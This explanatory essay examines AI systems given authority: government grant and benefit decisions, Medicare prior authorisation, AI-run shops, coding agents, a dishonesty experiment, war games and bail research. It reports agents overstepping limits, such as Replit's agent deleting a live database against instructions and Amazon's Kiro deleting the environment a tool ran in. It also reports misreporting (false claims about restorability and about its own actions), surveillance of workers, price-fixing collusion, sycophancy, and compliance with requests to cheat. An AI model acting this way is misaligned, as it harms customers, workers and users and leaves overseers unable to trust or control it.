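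There is no public record of errors yet. Gemini had drafted at least one aviation rule by January 2026, but the department had not published it, and a legal challenge would normally have to wait for a final rule. The plan may also be smaller than it sounds. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but a senior technology official in the same administration described such claims as mostly marketing. Mike Horton, the department's former acting head of AI, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought it made sense to try the tools, but with a lot of scepticism.

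### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a federal agency that funds research in subjects such as history and literature. Outside experts first review each application. By law, the chair then decides on it after hearing from a council of private citizens. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of the endowment's grants, worth over $100 million, in about three days.

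When scholars sued, the government gave the court 27 documents as the full record of the decision, none of which mentioned AI. The court ordered a proper search, which produced about 3,700 more. These showed that two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit President Trump created to cut spending, had run the process. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) describes how they worked.

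The endowment's staff had already rated each grant for its connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and a few related subjects. One of the DOGE employees, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that staff had marked as having no connection. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested a yes or no with an explanation of fewer than 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and neither he nor the other employee, Nate Cavanaugh, read any of the applications.

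ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, a study of ancient writings attributed to Moses, and a plan to digitise old medical books that have flaps readers can lift. Its answer for the medical books said the plan promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

Some of these answers are plain mistakes, and a more capable model would presumably have got the plastics book right. Others are reasonable answers to a bad question. A project to digitise African-American newspapers arguably does "relate at all" to diversity, and a more capable model might well have given the same answer. But Congress had told the endowment to support work on minority cultures, so a link to diversity was no reason to cancel the project.

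McMahon also suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that its user wanted reasons to cancel and supplied them. This would fit research findings on sycophancy, though nobody seems to have tested it by wording the question more neutrally.

ChatGPT probably had much less authority over the grant cancellations than it appeared to have. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, or under 3%. Most of the spared grants were for archives such as the papers of George Washington. The endowment's acting chair, Michael McDonald, asked DOGE to spare the grants whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, and Fox and Cavanaugh refused. So a "no" from ChatGPT would not have reliably protected a grant. The software mainly provided a written reason beside each grant, which made it look as if somebody had considered each case individually.

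Most of the real authority had passed from McDonald to two people with no experience in government or awarding grants. McDonald didn't know they had used ChatGPT. He wrote to Fox, "It's your decision." DOGE employees then wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an outside email account. Cavanaugh later testified that reducing the federal deficit mattered more than the income people lost, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026).

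On 7 May 2026 the court ruled that the cancellations violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. It also blocked the government from carrying them out. The case is now before a federal appeals court, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. Even if the ruling stands, it won't undo all the harm. Some scholars had taken leave from their jobs because the grant required it, and one lost a fellowship that depended on the money.

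### Medicare's approval trial

The traditional version of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays for most procedures without advance approval. Since January 2026, a trial called WISeR has required approval in six states for 13 services, such as steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. Private companies use AI to review the requests.

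Officials argue that advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). The agency that runs Medicare cites an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is wasted, and it applies advance approval to services it believes patients often don't need. According to *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the agency also maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, so officially the software can only recommend a refusal.

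However, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in May that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. How much of that authority then passes to the software depends on how carefully the clinicians read each file, which nobody outside the companies seems to know.

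Much of the public evidence comes from a lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed in March 2026 to get the pilot program's records. The EFF published about 1,000 pages in September. Two of the companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved.

A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong, especially for services chosen because doctors may overuse them. Figures for Texas are a little more informative. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* gives an approval rate of 62% at first submission and 84% after review, so of the 38 requests in every 100 that failed at first, 22 were later approved. Many of those 22 may have failed because a document was missing rather than because anyone judged badly, but the patients had to wait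 either way.

The companies' pay gives them a reason to refuse requests. They receive a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, and they lose that payment if the patient wins on appeal. If a refusal that stands earns a company $500, and one in ten wrongly refused patients appeals and wins, a wrongful refusal earns $450 on average. The agency also cuts payments to companies with poor quality scores, but EFF found that the cut is only 5% to 10%. Even with a 10% cut, the wrongful refusal would earn $405, while an approval would earn nothing. The clinicians who review the software's recommendations work for these companies, so they are a weaker check than clinicians whose employer gains nothing either way.

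In October EFF released more than 800 further pages, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, introduced. They include letters in which the Medicare agency confronted four of the six companies. Hanson's account of the letters gives these details:

| Company and state | What the agency wrote in early 2026 | The company's written reply |
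|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal had missed an extended deadline | None in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | The faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
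| Virtix Health, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of refusals raised questions | None in the release |

Only the complaint about Virtix's refusals concerns the quality of the decisions. The rest are about portals and letters, which a more capable model wouldn't have fixed. These problems were harmful because doctors had to ask for approval before treatment. Lost paperwork can delay an operation under WISeR, where an unanswered request has much the same effect as a refusal, whereas before the trial it would have delayed a payment to the doctor.

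The companies were supposed to answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. In a survey by Washington State's hospital association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The survey isn't neutral evidence, because hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses to pay and a senator who opposes the trial published it. The letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

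Innovaccer's case also shows that a safer default was available. About a month before the launch, the company warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. The agency went ahead, and Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Automatic approval gave up the savings but should have protected patients from bad refusals. Even so, some doctors in Ohio complained in March of waiting weeks for a response.

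EFF's lawsuit seeks documents, so winning it wouldn't stop the trial, but Congress could. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal, though a Republican-led House committee had approved a ban on funding a month earlier. The temporary spending law that keeps the trial going expires on 11 December 2026. Unless Congress ends it sooner, the trial is due to run until the end of 2031. A planning document from 2025 lists cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions, although an answer that takes three days would come too late for an air ambulance even if it were always correct.

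### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays people with almost no other income R370 a month (about US$23), roughly half of what the government's statisticians say a person needs for food. In April 2022, new regulations required people to apply online and in many cases treated the automated checks as final, so software came close to making the decision itself.

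Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that the system simply checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases for signs of income. Any deposit could count, so a woman who borrowed R500 from her sister, or received money to pass on to a neighbour, could appear to earn a wage. As in Robodebt, the government drew the wrong conclusions from real records.

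The number of people receiving the grant fell from about 16 million when it began to 5.6 million in 2022. The government had estimated the target group at 18.3 million. Some of the people who dropped out may have found work or had money that the earlier checks missed, so the fall doesn't measure wrongful refusals, but two thirds of recipients are unlikely to have stopped being poor.

People who lost out could appeal, though again only online. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the groups challenging the system told the court that its databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time and that 99% of appeals failed. These are one side's figures, but if they are roughly right, appeals corrected very few errors. Suppose 3,000 people appeal, 1,000 of them qualify, and 30 succeed. Even if all 30 deserved to win, appeals have corrected only 3% of the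 errors. In the formula for harm, c would be at most 0.03, even though everyone had a formal right to challenge the decision. An appeal that only checks the same bank record again can't do much better.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed. At the August 2026 hearing, the judges questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online, and the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons 2026, *South Africa*).

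That figure covers more than fixing a faulty check. Paying R370 a month to all 18.3 million people in the target group would cost about R81 billion a year, so the Treasury must be counting a larger grant, more recipients or both. It would cost less to correct the errors by letting applicants explain a deposit to an official before they lose the grant, though millions of such conversations would also be expensive.

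The appeal court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. The government was holding back its plans for a permanent basic income until the court ruled, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

### A system that works within narrow limits

The best evidence of AI improving important decisions comes from a trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or one supported by AI. The software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Most scans then went to one radiologist, and the riskiest went to two. Radiologists still decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

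Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the software caused radiologists to miss many dangerous tumours. Interim results had already shown that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

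The software had some authority, despite its advisory role. If it gave a low score to a scan that showed a tumour, the woman lost her second reader without anyone separately deciding that this was safe for her. The trial's organisers limited the consequences of mistakes. A radiologist still looked at every scan, and a woman called back unnecessarily had further tests before treatment.

The researchers also measured the errors before anyone had to rely on the system nationally. A missed cancer is usually discovered eventually, so they could count the cancers that appeared after a clear result. A wrongly refused relief grant goes undetected unless the person manages to complain. The Medicare trial could have measured its errors in a similar way, for instance by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals and approvals. The agency says it scores the companies on accuracy, but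 their systems' error rates are still not public.

The Swedish trial covered one task in one country, with radiologists who could already do the job unaided. Its result doesn't support removing radiologists entirely, because every group still had at least one.

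## How do AI agents perform when they are put in charge?

Trials give a fairer picture of ordinary performance than scandals and lawsuits do, because researchers choose the task in advance and record harmless mistakes too. Many recent trials involve *AI agents*, which are models connected to tools such as email, a web browser or a payment card. An agent works through many steps without asking a person at each one.

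### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the AI company let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge and what to promise customers, who messaged it on Slack. It ordered goods from Andon Labs, an AI safety company that posed as the wholesaler and restocked the shop.

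Claudius lost money. An employee offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and it once promised to deliver orders in person wearing a blue blazer. It did refuse requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

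The shop did much better later that year with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by December, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), and the business had opened branches in New York and London. But Claudius was still easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a 1958 US law forbids. It offered an employee a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. After a staff member claimed, without evidence, that many colleagues had voted a certain way, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was now chief executive.

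Claudius could not pay for anything itself, so a person saw every purchase before it went through. But nobody had to approve the promises Claudius made, and these were most of the failures Anthropic describes from this phase.

### Better model or better procedures?

If authority and checks matter more than intelligence, new procedures should explain much of the improvement. Project Vend can't show whether they do, because Anthropic changed so much at once. Along with the newer models, Claudius got customer records, a display of what each item had cost, and links that let it collect payment before ordering. Its new instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The staff had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which would have raised profits by itself.

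Anthropic counts the required procedures among the changes that helped most. Prices rose and promised wait times grew longer, but both became more realistic. This judgement deserves some weight because it comes from people who watched the shop closely, but they didn't run the same model with and without the procedures.

Another new check worked badly. Anthropic installed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose discipline on Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also gave away revenue. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, as the research on correlated errors would predict.

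Anthropic also lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where reporters tried to break it. The shop there also had an AI chief executive. According to the news site Futurism, the shop started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

The effect of the model is easier to isolate in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives every model the same virtual vending machine, $500 and a year to make money, and averages five runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished with $7,524 and its successor GPT-6 Astra, which led the table in September 2026, with $15,515. Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,018 and Claude Opus 5 made $11,182. The tools and rules were the same for every model, so the models must account for most of these differences. All four results are far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy would earn. That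 figure, reported by Epoch AI, is a calculation rather than the score of a human player.

The evidence that better models run shops better is stronger than the evidence that procedures help, mainly because the effect of better models was measured properly. This counts somewhat against the view that the risk comes from the authority AI systems are given, at least for a job where profit is the only measure of success.

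However, profit is a poor measure of harm. Models in these simulations have lied to suppliers and fixed prices with competitors. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that large would occur about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to collude. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

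Collusion didn't simply increase with ability, since Fable 5 earned less than the older Opus 4.7. But collusion is a different kind of failure from selling tungsten at a loss, which a shop owner would notice as missing money. A cartel harms customers and can make the owner richer. The procedures that helped Claudius, such as checking costs before quoting a price, would not stop collusion.

### Shops on the street

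In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses with real premises, staff and customers. It gave an agent called Luna a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired people. In its first months it made false statements about what it had done, watched employees through the cameras and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan, according to the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an automatically generated entry in an incident database.

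In August Luna became known for firing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna only recommended the dismissal, and that people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but forgotten it, and it made the recommendation only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. One of the company's founders said a human manager would probably have acted much sooner.

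Luna therefore had less real authority over staff than the headlines suggested. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees everyone's pay, as Fortune (2026) also reports. In the formula for harm, this reduces L, the loss from an uncorrected mistake. It also means the trial can't show what happens to workers whose employer does whatever the software recommends.

An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, has managed a café in Stockholm since April 2026 and has had similar problems. Mona arranged electricity, internet, suppliers and a permit for outdoor tables, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the model can hold only a limited amount of text at once and loses track of older orders. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison,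 2026) quotes an account of Mona buying 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and staff warned that they would probably explode.

By mid-May the café had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken in $5,700 in sales. Business had not improved by November, when most days brought fewer than ten purchases and, on many of those days, the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the day's sales, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

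The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, lets models invent and launch their own businesses. The businesses on display in early December 2026 had between zero and four sales each, and all were losing money. One that prints funeral programmes was down $503. Many businesses started by people also lose money at first, and none of these trials has a human manager running an identical shop for comparison. But the trials do show that a good score in a simulated shop is weak evidence that a model can run a real one well.

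### What a 41% success rate means

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers a much wider range of work. AI agents received the briefs and files for projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People then judged whether each result was at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

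Fable 5.2 is a valuable assistant in this kind of work, but a mediocre replacement for the person who approves it. If a firm sent 100 such projects to clients without checking them, about 59 would fall short. If someone checked each one first, the firm could use the 41 good ones and pay freelancers to do the rest, which might save a lot of money.

The rate may not apply to other jobs. Most office jobs involve shorter and more repetitive tasks than these, and an agent may be far more reliable at them. The index also doesn't record how bad a failure is, so an ugly animation counts the same as an unsafe floor plan. Because the human work came from completed projects, the index doesn't show how often freelancers fail.

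Rapid improvement can increase the harm if it persuades people to stop checking. In October 2025 the agent failed on 97 projects in every 100, so an inspector who caught 95% of bad work would have let about 5 reach clients. No firm would have dismissed the inspector then, but some would if the agent succeeded 90% of the time. Without an inspector, that improved agent would send clients 10 bad projects in every 100.

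### Agents that deleted live systems

Software companies have given agents broader permissions than most other employers have, and some of the results are well documented. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent made by Replit. He had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored.

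The agent had permission to alter the live database, and the ban on changes existed only in its instructions. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. This separation is a stronger check than an instruction because it works even if the model ignores its instructions.

The *Financial Times* reported a similar case in February 2026. Two months earlier, engineers at Amazon had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem in a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending. Kiro deleted the environment the tool ran in and rebuilt it, which caused a 13-hour interruption in part of China. Kiro normally asks for approval before acting, but it could use the permissions of the engineer involved, which were wider than expected. Amazon called this user error rather than AI error, and began requiring a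 colleague to review such access.

That description serves Amazon's interests, but it is close to the authority view. The company fixed the permissions without waiting for a better model, though a better model would probably have made both accidents less likely too. Like the government scandals, these cases can't show how common such failures are, and human engineers also delete databases. Some agents have also used access that nobody meant to give them, which is harder to prevent.

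### People cheat more when a machine does it

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examines harm that arises when the machine does what its owner wants, which wasn't the case in any of the accidents above. It reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people.

In the basic task, a participant saw a die roll and reported the number. Higher numbers earned more money, so participants had a reason to lie. The researchers knew the true roll. Some participants reported the number themselves, while others had a machine report it and chose how the machine should behave.

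| How the participant reported | What cheating required | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Entering a false number | About 95% |
| By writing rules for the machine | Stating which false number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing examples for it to learn from | Picking a dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| By setting its goal | Turning a dial from accuracy towards profit | 12% to 16% |

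The machines in this experiment made no errors, and a more accurate one would have cheated just as much. The conditions differed in how explicitly people had to ask for a lie. A person who turned a dial towards profit could benefit from cheating without ever specifying it. The pattern was the same whether participants had to delegate or could choose to. An official who tells a system to "recover more overpayments" may be in a similar position, though no participant had a career or a budget at stake.

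In other experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or another person. They didn't consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to, but the machines were more likely to comply. When the instructions called for full cheating on the die rolls, the language models complied 93% of the time and the human agents 42%. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 61% and 26%.

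So if 100 people order a subordinate to cheat on the die rolls, more than half of the orders fail when the subordinates are human, and almost none fail when they are models. Adding warnings to the models' instructions reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective warning prohibited cheating in that specific task, and a developer could hardly write such a warning in advance for every possible job.

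The stakes were small, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may refuse more often, so the compliance rates are probably out of date. The results about the dial should stay valid longer because they concern people's behaviour, and any employer can still give an agent a vague goal and avoid asking how the agent achieves it.

### Simulated wars

No government is known to have let a language model decide whether to go to war, so researchers use war games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, sent a public signal and chose an action from a long list of options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear war was rare.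 No model chose to give in or withdraw, even when losing.

This agrees with older work. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) let five earlier models control eight imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes.

The 95% figure describes Payne's games and is not an estimate of what these models would do with real weapons. The games put two leaders in a severe crisis with no parliament, generals or allies to restrain them, and listed nuclear use as an ordinary menu option. The results also depended heavily on the setting. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when the game had a deadline. Models may also act differently when they identify a situation as one where nobody can get hurt. In the vending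 simulation, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real.

We also can't tell whether the models were unusually warlike without human players in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) made that comparison, using 214 national security experts and a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed on strategy but differed significantly in the individual actions they chose. The models in that study are now several generations old, and a government considering an AI adviser would need to repeat the comparison with the system it planned to use.

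## Are human officials more reliable, and do they catch the machine's errors?

Anyone who wants to limit what AI systems may decide has to say who will decide instead. If officials make more mistakes than the machine, limiting its authority will harm people. Research on bail gives this objection a good deal of support. The usual compromise is to let the machine recommend and a person decide, but this helps only if the person can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

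Bail suits this kind of research because the task is narrow. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The judge mainly has to predict whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Software can make the same prediction from a criminal record, and researchers can later check what the released defendants did.

### Bail in New York

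In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a program on past New York City cases to rank defendants by risk. In their simulations, letting the program choose whom to jail cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing a court date, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. The program was a collection of decision trees, far simpler than a current language model.

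Such estimates are hard to make because nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge jails 20 of 100 defendants, and the program would also jail 20, but only 10 of the same people. The program would release the other 10 whom the judge jailed. If the judge jailed them for a reason that isn't in the data, such as a threat against a witness, they are more dangerous than the program predicts, and the simulation overstates how well the program would do.

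Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with the missing data partly by using differences between judges. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they could see. They then had the program choose which of these people to jail until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would, and it still got better results than the stricter judge. This check doesn't cover defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed, but it suggests that missing data is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

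### How much judges differ

Differences between judges are also evidence about how reliable officials are. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023, later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city, where a defendant's judge depended largely on who was working that shift. Among similar defendants, the strictest judges released just over 70% and the most lenient more than 95%.

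Some of this could reflect different values, since a judge may think that jail is worse than a missed court date. But if judges agreed about who was risky, the strict ones would jail more of the risky defendants, and the people they released would behave better than those released by lenient judges. Angelova and colleagues found that both groups got into about as much trouble, which suggests that many judges were jailing the wrong people.

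Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour. Judges may also use less of the file than people assume. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a 2001 study in which Dhami and Ayton accurately modelled British bail decisions with a simple decision tree that used only a few facts. Judges who decide this way are following something close to an algorithm that nobody has written down or tested.

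### When judges overrule the software

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city already had software that provided risk scores and a recommendation, which they could ignore for any reason. They overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether the overrides helped by comparing each judge with the software at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. This avoids counting a judge as wrong just for being stricter or more lenient. By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the software. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the software's ranking.

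They also estimated that 69% of the judges did worse than a random choice of whom to release, but the standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. About 15.9% of the defendants whom judges released got into trouble, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the city had released everybody. Taken literally, this means that the people kept in jail would have been less likely to get into trouble than the people who went home. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, so the data are also consistent with judges having chosen more or less at random.

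The other 10% of judges beat the software, apparently by using information that it didn't use. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, whereas the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

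Letting only the good judges override would be difficult because the average judge had only about 600 cases in the data, too few to identify the good ones reliably. The good judges were about as experienced as the others and had similar politics. The one clear difference in background was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

### Showing judges the scores at random

Randomised trials give cleaner evidence on whether advice improves decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers chose at random whether the judge saw a score called the Public Safety Assessment, which is based on age and criminal history. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Seeing the score made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often but did not detectably improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions.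 Following the score automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge made alone, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well without it.

This result need not conflict with the mid-Atlantic one, because the two studies measured different things. Judges in Dane County who had not seen the score demanded cash bail in 25% of cases, while the score recommended it in 36%. A stricter rule tends to produce more needless bail even if it ranks defendants well. In the mid-Atlantic study, Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they measured only the ranking. An office that lets software decide also adopts its cutoff, which people chose, perhaps badly. The judges also had different information. In Dane County the judge decided at a hearing, while the mid-Atlantic judges generally decided from the report before speaking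 to the defendant.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model, Llama 3. They gave it the facts behind each score, told it to act as a Dane County judge and asked for a yes or no on cash bail. Although the prompt warned about unnecessary incarceration, the model was harsher than the real judge and less accurate overall. This is weak evidence about current models, because Llama 3 is several generations old and received only a dozen facts about each person. But the test does show how easy it is to build an automated judge that gives plausible reasons and sends more people to jail.

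In a second trial, in Utah, the judges were harsher than the score recommended. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when judges didn't see the score, they demanded cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 46.1% when they did see it.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 37,855 | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Share of cases in which judges who saw the advice went against it | 18% | 24% | 52% |
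| Who was harsher when they disagreed | Mixed | Usually the software | Usually the judge |
| Main result | Most judges' overrides increased misconduct | Advice made no detectable difference to accuracy | The answer depends on how bad needless bail is |

Whether the advice helped in Utah depends partly on how one weighs needless jail time against prevented crime, which data can't settle. The more weight someone gives to the harm done by cash bail, the better the decisions made with the score look, because the score led judges to demand cash bail less often.

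Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to commit a crime if released, but not whether bail would prevent it. Suppose two defendants have the same score of 30%. Bail would eliminate the first defendant's risk but leave the second's unchanged, so it is useful only for the first. An accurate prediction can therefore still lead to a bad decision, which means the studies of predictive skill provide only limited evidence about who should have authority.

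### Reviewers who agree too easily

Bail judges mostly fail as reviewers by rejecting good advice. Other reviewers show the opposite tendency, *automation bias*, and accept a machine's output when they should question it. They may miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, or follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured the second kind in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. In their study, 27 radiologists classified mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong.

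| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the cases in which the software's suggestion was wrong. If these reviewers were the only check on the software, the share of errors caught (c in the formula for harm) would range from about 0.2 to 0.46. The software's own error rate therefore matters a great deal, because readers will miss many of its mistakes. The successful Swedish screening trial shows that radiologists and software can still work well together despite this bias.

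Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collects similar evidence from policing. Officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they really were. Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong match. The city's police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

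Green reviewed 41 laws and policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone click a button. Fourteen rely on officials' discretion to disagree with the software. Seven require oversight to be "meaningful", but none defines the word precisely. Green concludes that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them. Worse, the policies make it easier to adopt bad software, since an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official overseeing it. That official also takes the blame when something goes wrong, even though someone more senior bought the system.

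The evidence for this conclusion is strong but not uniform. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the software's errors. People also don't always defer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a laboratory experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, participants with advice predicted better than those without it, but worse than the algorithm alone. So people can be too stubborn or too trusting, and an institution can't assume these errors will cancel out.

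### What a useful reviewer needs

The simplest requirement for catching errors is time. Green described human overseers as "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). The benefit office caseworker with eighty files to review in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each. That is enough to read the software's summary but rarely enough to phone an employer.

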